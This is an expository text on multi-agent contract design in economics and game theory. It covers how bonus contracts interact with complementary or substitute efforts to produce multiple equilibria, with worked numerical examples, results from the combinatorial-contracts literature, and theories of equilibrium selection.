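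In the mixed equilibrium, a higher bonus also makes agents less likely to work. For a bonus b between 2 and 4, the probability of working is 4/b − 1, which falls from 1 to 0 as the bonus rises. Vives and Vravosinos report that, in general, equilibria that fall when incentives strengthen are unstable. The probability makes more sense as the confidence an agent needs that his colleague will work before he will work himself. A higher bonus lowers this requirement. Allowing agents to randomize also does not widen the range of possible outcomes, because the greatest and least equilibria remain pure when each player's choice has a single dimension, as Echenique (2003) showed in *Mixed equilibria in games of strategic complementarities*.

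### Why everybody prefers the higher equilibrium

When each agent earns a bonus if the team succeeds, every agent is at least as well off in a higher equilibrium, where more agents work, as in a lower one. If an agent kept his effort from the lower equilibrium while his colleagues switched to the higher one, his effort cost would stay the same and he would collect his bonus more often, because more of his colleagues would be working. His own choice in the higher equilibrium must be at least as good for him as that. In the three-agent team with a bonus of 3 each, an agent's payoff is 2 if all work and 0.375 if all shirk.

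The argument holds only if an agent benefits from colleagues' effort, which complementarity alone does not ensure. In the common-shock example, a colleague's effort could only reduce an agent's pay, so the agents preferred to shirk.

Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, use the same reasoning to explain how an economy could get stuck at low output. They call this a coordination failure, in which everyone would gain if all changed together but nobody gains by changing alone. It can happen even without a conflict of interest. Milgrom and Roberts describe a firm whose managers all care only about its total profit and make complementary decisions. The most profitable plan is an equilibrium, but if there are others, managers who adjust to one another's past decisions may never reach it. The shared bonus in a team contract creates the same difficulty,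 although the agents also bear their own effort costs.

### When complementarity leaves only one equilibrium

So far agents could only work or shirk. Suppose instead that two agents each choose an effort level e between 0 and 1 − s, where s is the chance that a task gets done without any effort. The project succeeds with probability (s + e₁)(s + e₂). Effort costs k × e²/2, so each extra bit of effort costs more than the last.

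With a bonus b, a little more effort earns agent 1 an extra b × (s + e₂) per unit and costs him k × e₁ per unit. He does best where these are equal:

e₁ = (b/k) × (s + e₂),

or at the maximum of 1 − s if the formula gives more than that. The more his colleague works, the more he works, so efforts are complements for every value of s. The slope of his best response is b/k, the amount by which he raises his effort when his colleague adds one unit.

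If s = 0, zero effort is always an equilibrium, because an agent's effort achieves nothing when his colleague makes none. Milgrom and Roberts find the same in a model of traders who search for one another, where nobody searches if nobody else does. Whether there is a second equilibrium depends on the slope. With k = 2 and a bonus of 3, the slope is 1.5, and full effort by both is an equilibrium too, worth 2 to each agent. With a bonus of 1 the slope is 0.5, and zero effort is the only equilibrium. (At a slope of exactly 1, any effort level is an equilibrium so long as both agents choose it.)

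If s is even slightly above 0, there is only one equilibrium. Suppose s = 0.01, k = 2 and the bonus is 3. An agent whose colleague makes no effort now makes an effort of 0.015, since the colleague's task might get done anyway. The colleague's best response is 0.0375, the best response to 0.0375 is about 0.071, and by the ninth step the agents have reached the maximum of 0.99. The upward procedure therefore ends at full effort, as the downward one does.

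A smaller slope gives a unique equilibrium with less effort. With s = 0.1, k = 2 and a bonus of 1, repeated best responses starting from zero are 0.05, 0.075, 0.0875 and so on, while those starting from the maximum of 0.9 are 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and so on. Both sequences approach the equilibrium effort of 0.1. Each agent's payoff there is 0.03, but it would be 0.19 if both made full effort. The agents work too little even though the equilibrium is unique, because neither takes into account what his effort adds to the other's expected bonus.

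Cooper and John give general conditions on the slope of an agent's best response when all his colleagues choose the same effort. A game with identical agents and smooth payoffs can have several symmetric equilibria only if this slope is at least 1 somewhere, so that he matches or exceeds an increase by his colleagues. Such a slope does not guarantee several equilibria, as the case with s = 0.01 and a slope of 1.5 shows. But if the slope exceeds 1 at an equilibrium where effort is strictly between the lowest and highest possible levels, there must be other equilibria.

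A slope above 1 also makes an equilibrium unstable, because each response is larger than the change that caused it. With s = 0 and a slope of 1.5, even the smallest effort by either agent would move the team away from the zero-effort equilibrium, as each agent responded with more effort than the other. The complements team's shirking equilibrium is stable under small changes. At a bonus of 3, an agent keeps shirking until he thinks his colleague is more than 1/3 likely to work, so his response is zero for small changes and steep only at that threshold.

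The complements team is a case of this model, with s = 1/2 and a choice between efforts of 0 and 1/2. Setting k = 8 makes the higher effort cost 1, as before. If the agents could also choose any effort in between, the slope at a bonus of 3 would be 3/8, and both equilibria would disappear. Each agent would make an effort of 0.3, and the project would succeed with probability 0.64. The first bits of effort cost an agent less than they add to his expected bonus even if his colleague shirks, while the last bits cost more than they add even if his colleague works hard. If every bit of effort cost the same instead, an agent would switch from no effort to full effort once his colleague's effort passed 1/6, and both the working and shirking equilibria would return.

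## Do substitute efforts guarantee a single equilibrium?

Substitute efforts guarantee a single equilibrium if the principal pays enough for every agent to work. An agent whose bonus is large enough to make him work when all his colleagues work will also work when some of them shirk, because his own effort then matters more. With lower bonuses, substitute efforts usually don't guarantee a single equilibrium. The contract may then determine how many agents work but not which ones.

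### Why the minimum-bonus contract makes working dominant

Call the whole team N. The minimum-bonus contract pays agent i just enough to work when everybody else works:

b_i = c_i / [P(N) − P(N∖{i})].

Now suppose that only a smaller group S of his colleagues works. If the success function is submodular, agent i adds at least as much to S as he adds to the full team, so

b_i × [P(S ∪ {i}) − P(S)] ≥ b_i × [P(N) − P(N∖{i})] = c_i.

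He is therefore willing to work whatever the others do. With a bonus slightly above b_i, he strictly prefers to work, so working is dominant and the only equilibrium is for everyone to work.

In the substitutes team, this bonus is 4.

| Substitutes team, bonus of 4 | Agent 2 works | Agent 2 shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 works | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Agent 1 shirks | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

At a bonus of exactly 4, an agent whose colleague works is indifferent between working and shirking, so one agent shirking is still an equilibrium. Any higher bonus eliminates that equilibrium. In the complements team, the minimum bonus is 2, but the shirking equilibrium remains at every bonus up to 4.

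Halac's lecture states a general result for decreasing externalities. The cheapest payments under which everybody takes part in at least one equilibrium are also the cheapest under which everybody takes part in every equilibrium. Halac assumes that the principal can observe actions and pay for them directly, but the argument also applies to hidden effort because of the inequality above.

The principal pays nothing extra here to remove the other equilibria, but the minimum-bonus contract is itself expensive. When both agents work, the substitutes team costs the principal 8, compared with 4 for the complements team under its own minimum-bonus contract, because the second worker in the substitutes team adds only 1/4 to the chance of success.

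### Lower bonuses fix the number of workers, not their names

Suppose that n identical agents receive the same bonus b and that k of them work. The workers are content if the last of them contributes enough to justify his effort, and the shirkers are content if one more worker would contribute too little:

b × [P(k) − P(k−1)] ≥ c ≥ b × [P(k+1) − P(k)].

Since contributions fall as k rises, only one value of k satisfies both conditions, unless the bonus lies exactly on a threshold. But the conditions depend only on the number of workers, so any k of the n agents can be the workers. This gives n! / [k!(n−k)!] pure equilibria.

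Suppose ten engineers carry out the earlier search for a fault. Each finds it with probability 1/2 if he works and never if he shirks, and effort costs 1. The k-th engineer to work adds (1/2)^k to the chance of success, so he needs a bonus of 2^k to be willing to work.

| Bonus to each engineer | Number who work | Pure equilibria | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 8 to 16 | 3 | 120 | 0.875 |
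| 32 to 64 | 5 | 252 | 0.969 |
| 512 to 1,024 | 9 | 10 | 0.998 |
| above 1,024 | 10 | 1 | 0.999 |

The ten-agent complements team has two pure equilibria at every bonus between 2 and 1,024, while the ten engineers have at least ten over the same range.

There are also mixed equilibria. In the substitutes team, an agent whose colleague works with probability q adds (2 − q)/4 to the chance of success, so at a bonus b between 2 and 4 he is indifferent between working and shirking when q = 2 − 4/b. At a bonus of 3, each agent works with probability 2/3, so both work with probability 4/9, only one works with probability 4/9, and neither works with probability 1/9. The project succeeds with probability 29/36, or about 0.81, which is slightly better for the principal than the 0.75 of the pure equilibria. For the ten engineers, randomizing slightly lowers the chance of success. At a bonus of 10,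 each works with probability 0.33, and the chance of success is 0.83 instead of 0.875.

The probability of working rises with the bonus in the substitutes team but falls in the complements team. The mixed equilibrium is still fragile. An agent who thinks his colleague works with probability 0.7 instead of 2/3 will shirk, his colleague will respond by working, and the two will end up in a pure equilibrium.

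When effort is hidden, a principal can sometimes profit from such randomizing, even with two substitute agents, though only in a narrow range of cases. *Mixed Strategies in Combinatorial Agency* (Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan, 2014) shows this in the combinatorial agency model, which the three introduced in 2006 and which began the computational study of team contracts. In this model, each agent has his own task, and a logical rule such as AND (every task must succeed) or OR (one success is enough) determines whether the project succeeds. If the principal could observe effort, it would never gain from randomizing. With hidden effort, the gain is at most about 15 percent in one family of OR projects with identical agents, and there is no gain if the success function is supermodular.

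Babaioff and colleagues let the principal pick its favourite equilibrium and suggest it to the agents. They mention the stricter requirement that there be only one equilibrium, but do not pursue it.

### A disagreement instead of a lack of confidence

The principal has less to fear from the engineers' 120 pure equilibria than from the two equilibria of the ten-agent complements team. At a bonus of 10, exactly three engineers work in each of the 120, and the chance of success is always 7/8. At the same bonus, the complements team succeeds for certain in one equilibrium and with probability 1/1,024 in the other.

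The agents also face a different problem. In the complements team, doubt about whether his colleague will work discourages an agent from working. In the substitutes team at a bonus of 3, each agent prefers the equilibrium in which the other works, and he is less willing to work if he is assured that his colleague will.

The principal's indifference between the equilibria depends on the agents being identical. Suppose that an expert working alone finds the fault with probability 0.9, a novice alone with probability 0.5, and the two together with probability 0.95. Effort costs each of them 1, and each is offered a bonus of 2.1 if the fault is found. In one equilibrium only the expert works, since the novice would add just 0.05 to the chance of success. In another only the novice works, since the expert would add 0.45, which is worth 2.1 × 0.45 = 0.945 to him, slightly less than his cost of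 effort. The chance of success is 0.9 in the first equilibrium and 0.5 in the second.

### Naming the workers

The principal can ensure a single equilibrium by choosing which agents should work. It pays the others nothing, so they shirk. It pays each chosen agent slightly more than the minimum needed to make him work when all the other chosen agents work. By the argument for the full team, working is then his best choice whatever the other chosen agents do. For instance, if the principal chooses only the expert and pays the novice nothing, the only equilibrium is for the expert to work alone.

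This also saves money, because under equal bonuses the shirkers collect too. Suppose that finding the fault is worth 100 to the principal. A bonus of 8 for each of the ten engineers gets three of them to work and leaves the principal with an expected profit of 7/8 × (100 − 80) = 17.5. Naming three engineers and paying only them gives 7/8 × (100 − 24) = 66.5. (Naming two, at a bonus of 4 each, is better still and gives 69.)

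In the substitutes team, offering just one agent a bonus of 2 gives a 3/4 chance of success. If success is worth V, the principal then earns 0.75 × (V − 2), compared with V − 8 when both agents work and 0.25 × V when neither does. It should therefore hire exactly one agent when V is between 3 and 26. Feldman's (2025) survey of the field, *Combinatorial Contract Design*, gives an example in which the first agent's effort also adds 1/2 to the chance of success and the second's adds 1/4. Getting both to work there would require promising each of them the project's entire value.

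Feldman describes equilibria as "essentially unique" when agents can only work or shirk and the success function is submodular. This is true of contracts that use pay to single out who should work, but not of all contracts, and ten equal bonuses of 10 are a counterexample. An employer that must pay everybody the same cannot single out workers this way, and equal pay can also reduce the reward the team achieves. In an example from *Equal-Pay Contracts* (2026), one of two agents can choose between tasks. A contract that promises him almost the whole reward has a single, good equilibrium, while no affordable equal-pay contract achieves more than a tiny fraction of that reward in any equilibrium.

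### When agents choose among several tasks

The dominance argument relies on each agent having only two choices. If an agent can choose among several tasks, a second, much worse equilibrium can appear even though all pairs of tasks are substitutes or independent.

*Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2024) shows how with an example. In its model the agents receive shares of the reward, so if the project is worth 1, a share of 0.33 is a bonus of 0.33. Agent 1 can do a quick fix at a cost of 0.1, a full repair at a cost of 0.24, both or neither. Agent 2 can run a test, whose cost we set at 0.01.

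| Agent 1's work | Chance of success without the test | Chance of success with the test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1/4 |
| Quick fix | 7/16 | 9/16 |
| Full repair | 3/4 | 1 |
| Both | 7/8 | 1 |

Suppose that agent 1 has a share of 0.33 and agent 2 a share of 0.05. If agent 2 runs the test, agent 1 gets 0.33 − 0.24 = 0.09 from the full repair and about 0.086 from the quick fix, so he does the repair. Without the test, he gets 0.0075 from the repair and about 0.044 from the quick fix, so he does the quick fix. Agent 2's test adds 1/4 to the chance of success after a full repair, which is worth 0.0125 to him, but only 1/8 after a quick fix, which is worth about 0.006. He therefore runs the test only if agent 1 does the repair.

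The contract has two equilibria: one with the repair and the test, where the principal earns 0.62, and one with the quick fix alone, where the principal earns 0.27. Substitution between tasks causes this multiplicity. The test makes the quick fix less useful but does not affect the value of the repair, so it pushes agent 1 towards the repair. If one agent does less, the other then does less too, as when efforts are complements.

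In this case, a share slightly above 0.08 solves the problem. Agent 2 then runs the test whatever agent 1 does, and the principal still earns almost 0.59. But Feldman reports other submodular examples in which the principal earns far more in the best equilibrium of the best contract than any contract can guarantee across all its equilibria.

### The doubling lemma

Dütting and colleagues use what they call the doubling lemma to show how large this fraction can be. Let f(S) be the expected reward when the agents carry out the set of actions S. They call S subset stable under a contract if no agent would gain by dropping some of his actions in S. This is weaker than equilibrium, since an agent may still gain by adding actions or switching to others. The lemma states that if S is subset stable and f is submodular, then doubling every share and adding a tiny amount guarantees an expected reward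 of at least f(S)/2 in every pure equilibrium.

The proof is short if each agent can only work or shirk. Let T be the group that works in some equilibrium of the doubled contract, and take an agent i who belongs to S but not to T. He is willing to work in S for a share α_i, so his contribution to S is worth at least c_i / α_i. He is unwilling to join T for twice that share, so his contribution to T would be worth at most c_i / (2α_i). He would therefore add at most half as much to T as he adds to S.

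Now let all such agents join T together. Because f is submodular, the reward rises by no more than the sum of what each would add alone, and this is at most half of the sum of their contributions in S. Submodularity also keeps that last sum from exceeding f(S). Hence

f(S) ≤ f(S ∪ T) ≤ f(T) + f(S)/2,

and so f(T) is at least f(S)/2.

This guarantees the reward but not the principal's profit. In the repair example, doubling the shares removes the bad equilibrium but leaves the principal with 1 − 0.66 − 0.10 = 0.24, less than the 0.27 it earned in that equilibrium. The lemma is most useful when the original shares are small. If they add up to at most 1/4, the doubled shares add up to at most about 1/2, so the principal keeps at least about half of a reward that is at least half as large as f(S). Dütting and colleagues find a contract with shares this small whenever no single agent is responsible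 for most of the reward. Otherwise, they build the contract around one agent. In both cases, every pure equilibrium gives the principal at least a constant fraction of the best possible profit, however large the team.

### Agents who learn instead of reasoning

A large team may never settle into a pure equilibrium. Coarse correlated equilibrium is a broader notion that allows any joint pattern of behaviour, including one in which the agents' choices depend on a common signal. It requires only that no agent would do better by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others kept to the pattern. In the substitutes team at a bonus of 3, for example, the agents could toss a coin each time to decide who works. Each then gets 1.75 on average, more than the 1.625 from always working or the 1.5 from always shirking. Many common rules for learning from experience lead agents to such patterns.

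Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts*, extend the doubling lemma to this larger set. If the principal multiplies the shares by γ, every coarse correlated equilibrium has an expected reward of at least

½ × (1 − 1/γ) × f(S).

Doubling therefore guarantees a quarter of the original reward, compared with half in pure equilibria. They also prove that no coarse correlated equilibrium, under any contract, earns the principal more than a constant multiple of what the principal could earn from a pure equilibrium. This settles a question about mixed equilibria that Babaioff and colleagues left open. Together, the two results imply that a principal with a submodular reward function can compute a contract whose worst coarse correlated equilibrium earns a constant fraction of what the best one under any contract earns.

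"Constant" means that the fraction does not shrink as the team grows, though it may still be small. The proof about the best coarse correlated equilibrium, for example, allows for a factor of 112. The theorems show that a large team of substitutes cannot collapse completely under a well-chosen contract, but they do not estimate what a principal would lose in practice.

### Where the guarantee ends

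The guarantee fails for a slightly wider class of reward functions called XOS. A reward function is additive if each action adds a fixed amount regardless of the other actions. It is XOS if it is the maximum of several additive functions. Every submodular function is XOS, but under an XOS function an action's marginal contribution can fall and then rise as the team takes more actions.

Dütting and colleagues construct a team of n agents who can each work or shirk. One worker produces a reward of 2/n, and a group of two or more produces its size divided by n. With ten agents, the reward is 0.2 for one or two workers, 0.3 for three, and so on up to 1. Effort costs each agent 1/(2n²), which is 0.005 in this example. If the principal gives each agent 5% of the reward, it is an equilibrium for all of them to work, and the principal keeps half of the reward.

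But there is also an equilibrium in which one agent works alone. A second worker would add nothing to the reward, so he prefers to shirk however large his share. Every other contract also has an equilibrium with at most one worker. If several agents work in some equilibrium of a contract, each contributes at most 0.1 there, so his share must be at least 0.05. Any one of them would contribute 0.2 by working alone, which is more than enough to keep him working, and nobody else would have a reason to join him. With at most one worker, the principal earns at most 2/n, which is 0.2 in a team of ten and 0.02 in a team of a hundred. In the best equilibrium of the best contract, the principal always earns 0.5.

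Computer scientists call XOS functions "complement-free" because two groups never produce more together than the sum of what they would produce separately. The label is misleading about incentives, because one agent's effort can still encourage another to work. In the example, once one agent is working, the next adds nothing and the one after that adds 0.1, so the second agent's effort gives the third a reason to work. Substitute efforts guarantee a single equilibrium only if marginal contributions fall with each additional agent.

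### Finding the best equilibrium and the best contract

A principal with a large team also has to compute its contract. Ezra and colleagues compare this computation under complements and substitutes when there are just two agents, each with many possible actions. The best contract is always a critical contract, which consists of the lowest shares that support a particular equilibrium. In their analysis, the principal needs a manageable number of critical contracts, a way to search through them, and a way to find the best equilibrium of each.

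| Reward function | Number of critical contracts | Searching through them | Best equilibrium of a given contract | Best contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matroid rank | Manageable | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Weighted matroid rank | Manageable | Easy | Hard to approximate closely | Constant fraction, but not arbitrarily close |
| Gross substitutes (restricted cases) | Manageable | Hard | Easy | Constant fraction, but not arbitrarily close |
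| Supermodular | Can be enormous | Easy relative to their number | Easy | No fixed fraction |

With complements, the downward procedure finds the principal's favourite equilibrium, but there can be too many critical contracts to search. With m actions in total, their number can grow about as fast as 2 to the power of √m. Ezra and colleagues show that this is the only obstacle, because an exact algorithm exists whose running time depends on the number of critical contracts. Their negative result concerns guaranteeing a fraction of the best profit. For a fixed number of agents, a fast algorithm can still come within any chosen absolute distance of the best profit, which is of little use only when that profit is very small.

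With substitutes, choosing the equilibrium can be the hard part. For example, two agents might build links in a network where each link has a value and the reward is the total value of the best set of links without loops. This reward is a weighted matroid rank function. In a construction by Ezra and colleagues, either agent can build each of many links, but in equilibrium they never both build the same one. Every division of these links between the agents can be part of an equilibrium, and some divisions earn the principal more than others. The two equilibria of the substitutes team at a bonus of 3 are the smallest case of this question of who does what, which here arises for every link. Finding a nearly best division is as hard as a known intractable problem about splitting sets, unless all links have the same value.

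Gross substitutes are a class of submodular functions in which raising the price of some actions never makes the others less attractive. In the hard cases, the most profitable equilibrium exists at only one pair of shares, where one agent is indifferent. Paying that agent slightly more leads the other agent to drop some of their own actions, so examining nearby contracts does not reveal that the most profitable one exists. By contrast, when efforts are complements, higher shares never reduce anyone's effort.

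Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani (2026), in *Settling the Complexity Landscape of Multi-Agent Contracts with Binary Actions*, study large teams with submodular rewards, where each agent can only work or shirk. Earlier algorithms guaranteed the principal 1/258 of the best possible profit, and theirs raises this to about 1/3.3. It needs a way to find the best group of agents at given prices. If it can look up only the reward that a given group produces, the guarantee is about 1/6.1, up from 1/643. For ultra functions, a related class that includes gross substitutes but allows some complementarity, they prove that the shortfall of any fast algorithm can grow exponentially with the number of agents, so no comparable guarantee is possible.

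## Which equilibrium should one expect the agents to play?

At a bonus of 3, both agents working and both shirking are Nash equilibria for the complements team, and the definition of Nash equilibrium doesn't determine which one they will play. To predict what a contract will achieve, the principal has to assume something about how the agents form their expectations. If they can agree to play the equilibrium they both prefer, equal bonuses above 2 are enough to make both work. If each thinks the other is equally likely to work or shirk, the bonuses must be above 8/3. A cautious principal who plans for the worst equilibrium must set them above 4.

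### The equilibrium the agents prefer

Suppose the two agents expect to shirk but can talk before the project starts, and one proposes that both work. Each would then get 2 instead of 0.75, and neither would break the agreement, because working is the best response to a colleague who works. If they had expected to work, they would not both accept a proposal to do anything else.

In *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987) turned this reasoning into a general test for players who can discuss their plans freely but cannot make binding commitments. An agreement is coalition-proof if no group can gain from a joint deviation that would itself survive further deviations by its members. Moreno and Wooders (1996) contrast this test with Aumann's older notion of a strong Nash equilibrium, which rules out every profitable joint deviation, even one that its members would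 then abandon.

The comparison contract for salespeople shows the difference between a strong equilibrium and a coalition-proof one. Its bonus of slightly more than 25 for succeeding alone makes working dominant, but each agent would get about 3 if both shirked, instead of 1 if both worked. Both working is therefore not a strong equilibrium. It is still coalition-proof, because each agent would gain about 2 by secretly breaking an agreement to shirk.

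Milgrom and Roberts, in *Strongly Coalition-Proof Equilibria in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, show that if efforts are complements and each agent benefits from the others' effort, only the greatest equilibrium is strongly coalition-proof. A shared bonus meets both conditions. A principal who trusts the agents to discuss what they will do can therefore use the minimum-bonus contract, which costs a total of 4 in the complements team.

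The same theorem selects the least equilibrium if agents lose from each other's effort. They do in the common-shock example, so one should expect agents who can talk to agree to shirk there. In the substitutes team at a bonus of 3, both one-worker equilibria are coalition-proof, because any change that helps the worker hurts the shirker.

This approach is weak because the agents may not believe each other. An agent in the complements team who secretly plans to shirk gets 1.5 if his colleague works and 0.75 if his colleague shirks, so he too would urge his colleague to work. His promise to work therefore reveals little about his plans. Talk can still help. In the laboratory games of *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?* (2000), it moved pairs towards the better equilibrium.

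### Treating the colleague as a coin toss

If the agents cannot talk and have no history to go on, each might think his colleague equally likely to work or shirk. Under the definition in lecture notes from MIT, an action in a symmetric game with two players and two actions is risk dominant if it is the best reply to those odds. In the complements team, an agent's expected marginal contribution is then the average of 1/4 and 1/2, or 3/8. He works if b × 3/8 exceeds 1, so the bonus must exceed 8/3.

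*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) derives equal odds from a small amount of doubt about payoffs. In a global game, payoffs are random and each player observes them with a little noise. The paper shows that in games with two players and two actions, as the noise vanishes, repeatedly eliminating dominated strategies leaves each player with only the risk-dominant action.

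The complements team at a bonus of 3 illustrates the argument. Suppose both agents have the same effort cost but don't know it exactly. Beforehand, any cost in a wide range is about equally likely, and each agent then gets his own slightly inaccurate estimate. Working is dominant if the cost is below 0.75, and shirking is dominant if it is above 1.5. An agent whose estimate is exactly 1.5 thinks his colleague's estimate is as likely to be above 1.5 as below. The colleague therefore works with probability at most 1/2, so working gains the agent at most 3 × 3/8 − 1.5 = −0.375. He shirks, and so does an agent with a slightly lower estimate.

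This extends the range of estimates at which agents shirk, and the same argument then applies to an agent at the new edge of that range. The process stops at 1.125, where an agent who thinks his colleague is equally likely to work or shirk is indifferent between the two. The reverse argument starts from 0.75 and shows that agents work at all estimates below 1.125. If the estimates are accurate, both agents therefore work when the true cost is 1 and shirk when it is 1.2, even though both working would be an equilibrium at 1.2 if they knew the cost exactly.

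Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, emphasise that a little doubt is enough for this. Suppose both agents estimate the cost at 1.2. If their estimates are accurate enough, each is almost certain that the cost is below 1.35, almost certain that the other is almost certain of this, and so on for any finite number of levels. They still shirk. They could sustain working together if it were common knowledge that the cost was below 1.35, which would require the chain to continue forever. Morris and Shin add that agents need not reason this way, because someone who assumes the other is equally likely to work or shirk will make the same choice.

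With more agents, equal odds apply to the number of colleagues who work, not to each colleague separately. In the three-agent version of the complements team, an agent at the cutoff is equally likely to have the lowest, middle or highest estimate of the cost, so he expects zero, one or two colleagues to work with probability 1/3 each. His average contribution is (1/8 + 1/4 + 1/2)/3 = 7/24, and he needs a bonus above 24/7, or about 3.43. (Tossing a separate coin for each colleague would give about 3.56.)

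### The potential function

The same answer comes from a single function that tracks the incentives of all the agents at once. For a group S of workers, define

Φ(S) = P(S) − the sum of c_i / b_i over the agents in S.

If agent i joins S, Φ changes by

P(S ∪ {i}) − P(S) − c_i / b_i,

which is his gain from working divided by his bonus. Φ therefore rises exactly when the agent who changes his choice is better off. A function with this property is called a potential, and a group of workers is a pure equilibrium if no single agent's switch would raise it. The potential exists for every success function, whether efforts are complements or substitutes.

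| Potential at a bonus of 3 | Nobody works | One works | Both work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements team | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Substitutes team | 1/4 | 5/12 | 1/3 |

For the complements team, the potential has two peaks, one where both agents work and one where both shirk, and potential maximisation predicts the higher one. Both working has the higher potential if 1 − 2/b > 1/4, which again means a bonus b above 8/3. At a bonus of 2.5, potential maximisation therefore predicts shirking, even though the agents would prefer the working equilibrium (1.5 each instead of 0.625).

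If the bonuses differ, the condition becomes 1/b₁ + 1/b₂ < 3/4. Risk dominance gives the same condition, although it is defined differently when the players' payoffs differ. It compares the products of what the two agents would lose by leaving each equilibrium alone, so working is risk dominant if

(b₁/2 − 1)(b₂/2 − 1) > (1 − b₁/4)(1 − b₂/4),

and multiplying this out leaves 1/b₁ + 1/b₂ < 3/4.

A result in *Potential Games* (Yildiz, 2024) implies that, for n identical agents with rising contributions and equal bonuses, the potential is highest when each agent does what would be best if every possible number of the others were equally likely to work. All working therefore has the highest potential if b exceeds n × c / [P(n) − P(0)]. The answers under the three assumptions differ more as the complements team grows.

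| Number of agents | Equal bonus needed if agents play their preferred equilibrium | If they play the equilibrium with the highest potential | If they play the worst equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.67 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.43 | 8 |
| 10 | 2 | 10.01 | 1,024 |

With substitutes, the potential can be used to select an equilibrium when the agents differ. In the earlier example of a search by an expert and a novice, with bonuses of 2.1, the potential is about 0.42 when only the expert works and 0.02 when only the novice does. In the substitutes team, the two one-worker equilibria have the same potential, so it does not select between them.

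There are good reasons to predict that the agents will play the equilibrium that maximises the potential. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, 2003) extends the global-games argument to any number of players and actions, but shows that the surviving outcome may depend on the details of the noise. This dependence does not arise under bonus contracts when efforts are complements, because in supermodular games with a potential of this kind the surviving outcome is the one that maximises the potential.

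However, the potential does not measure how much agents gain or lose from each other's choices. Milchtaich gives two coordination games with the same potential. In the first, the players each get 3 in the potential-maximising equilibrium and 0 in the other. In the second, they each get 0 in the potential-maximising equilibrium and 1 in the other. If the players could talk, they would have an obvious reason to choose the other equilibrium in the second game.

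What participants are uncertain about also matters for policy. Heijmans (2023), in *Unraveling Coordination Problems*, studies subsidies for taking part in a joint project when participants are unsure of their payoffs. In a simple example with two participants, the project succeeds only if both take part. Taking part costs each of them c, and success gives each a payoff of v. If not taking part is worth just under zero, a subsidy of c − v/2 each is enough. With a cost of 1 and a payoff of 1.5, that is 0.25 each. A planner who feared the worst equilibrium would cover one participant's whole cost, a subsidy of 1. Sákovics and Steiner also use a global game, but the uncertainty in their model is about how many participants the project needs. Heijmans notes that they found the planner should fully subsidise some participants and give the others nothing.

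### Planning for the worst equilibrium

A principal may not want to rely on any of these theories. *Adversarial coordination and public information design* (Inostroza and Pavan, 2025) considers an authority that discloses information about a bank whose investors might run. The authority does not trust the market to behave favourably, so it judges each policy by the rationalizable behaviour that is worst for the authority. If it trusted the market, it could just recommend what investors should do. Instead, its policy has to make investing dominant for some investors, so that the others can count on them to invest.

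For the complements team, this means planning for shirking whenever shirking is an equilibrium. Equal bonuses would each have to exceed 4 to rule it out, but only one agent needs that much. If his bonus is slightly above 4, the other agent can count on him to work and needs only slightly more than 2, for a total of about 6.

Suppose success is worth 20 to the principal. The safe contract earns the principal 14. The minimum-bonus contract earns 16 if the agents work and 4 if they shirk, so it is better on average only if the principal thinks they will work with probability above 5/6. If success is worth only 8, the safe contract earns 2, the minimum-bonus contract earns 4 if the agents work and 1 if they shirk, and the required probability falls to 1/3. Protection against shirking is worth more when the project is more valuable, because the safe contract costs the principal 2 in both cases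 if the agents work, but if they shirk it earns 10 more than the minimum-bonus contract on the larger project and only 1 more on the smaller.

The compromise of 8/3 each totals 5.33, only 0.67 less than the safe contract. If the project is worth 20, the principal must be about 94 percent sure that the agents will work before this saving is worth the risk.

Chan (2025), in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, objects to designing contracts for either the best or the worst case. Agents may reject a contract designed for the best case if they are less optimistic than the principal hoped, and a contract designed for the worst case can give up large profits if agents are more optimistic. Chan proves that when payments depend on observed actions, the same contract is best under potential maximisation and under every more pessimistic prediction. This result does not directly cover bonuses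 for success.

The team's history may be the best guide to which equilibrium the agents will play. Agents who have worked well together for years have little reason to start expecting each other to shirk, so a principal who pays to remove the shirking equilibrium is guarding against a belief that nobody holds. A new team offers no such assurance. In a team with a long history of shirking, each project confirms everyone's low expectations. Such a team needs either credible communication or a contract that makes at least one agent work whatever he expects the others to do.

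### When one equilibrium is not enough

Agents who have never worked together may hold wrong beliefs about each other, and this can lead one of them to shirk even when the only equilibrium is for everyone to work. A principal planning for the worst could guard against this by offering a contract that makes working each agent's only rationalizable choice.

If efforts are complements, any unique equilibrium already meets this extra requirement. Every agent is then most discouraged by the belief that all colleagues who might still shirk will shirk, and the agents can reach the equilibrium by reasoning alone, following the steps of the upward procedure. For identical agents with equal bonuses, a result of Milgrom and Roberts implies that one need only check that all working is the only symmetric pure equilibrium.

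Without complementarity, the belief that most discourages one agent may differ from the belief that most discourages another, and the two may be inconsistent. Wu (2024), in *Unique Implementation in Team Production*, asks when this matters, using technologies that are neither supermodular nor submodular. Such technologies need at least three agents, because a two-agent technology is always supermodular or submodular, and is both when neither agent's effort affects the other's contribution.

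In Wu's first example, three identical agents each have an effort cost of 1/2, and the project succeeds with probability 0, 1/2, 2/3 or 1 when none, one, two or three of them work. The first worker adds 1/2 to the probability of success, the second adds only 1/6 because two people who disagree are deadlocked, and the third adds 1/3 by breaking ties. An agent therefore needs a bonus of 1 to work alone, 3 to join one colleague and 3/2 to join two.

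The minimum-bonus contract pays each agent 3/2, a total of 4.5. All working is then an equilibrium, but so is any one agent working alone, since nobody wants to be the second. The lone worker's bonus is already more than he needs to keep working, so the principal can remove these three equilibria only by making someone join him, whoever he is. If only one agent had a bonus of 3, he could be the lone worker, and nobody would join him. Two agents therefore need slightly more than 3, while the third needs only slightly more than 3/2, for a total just above 7.5. The first two then work whatever they expect the others to do, and the third works because he knows they will, so all working is the only equilibrium and also the only rationalizable outcome.

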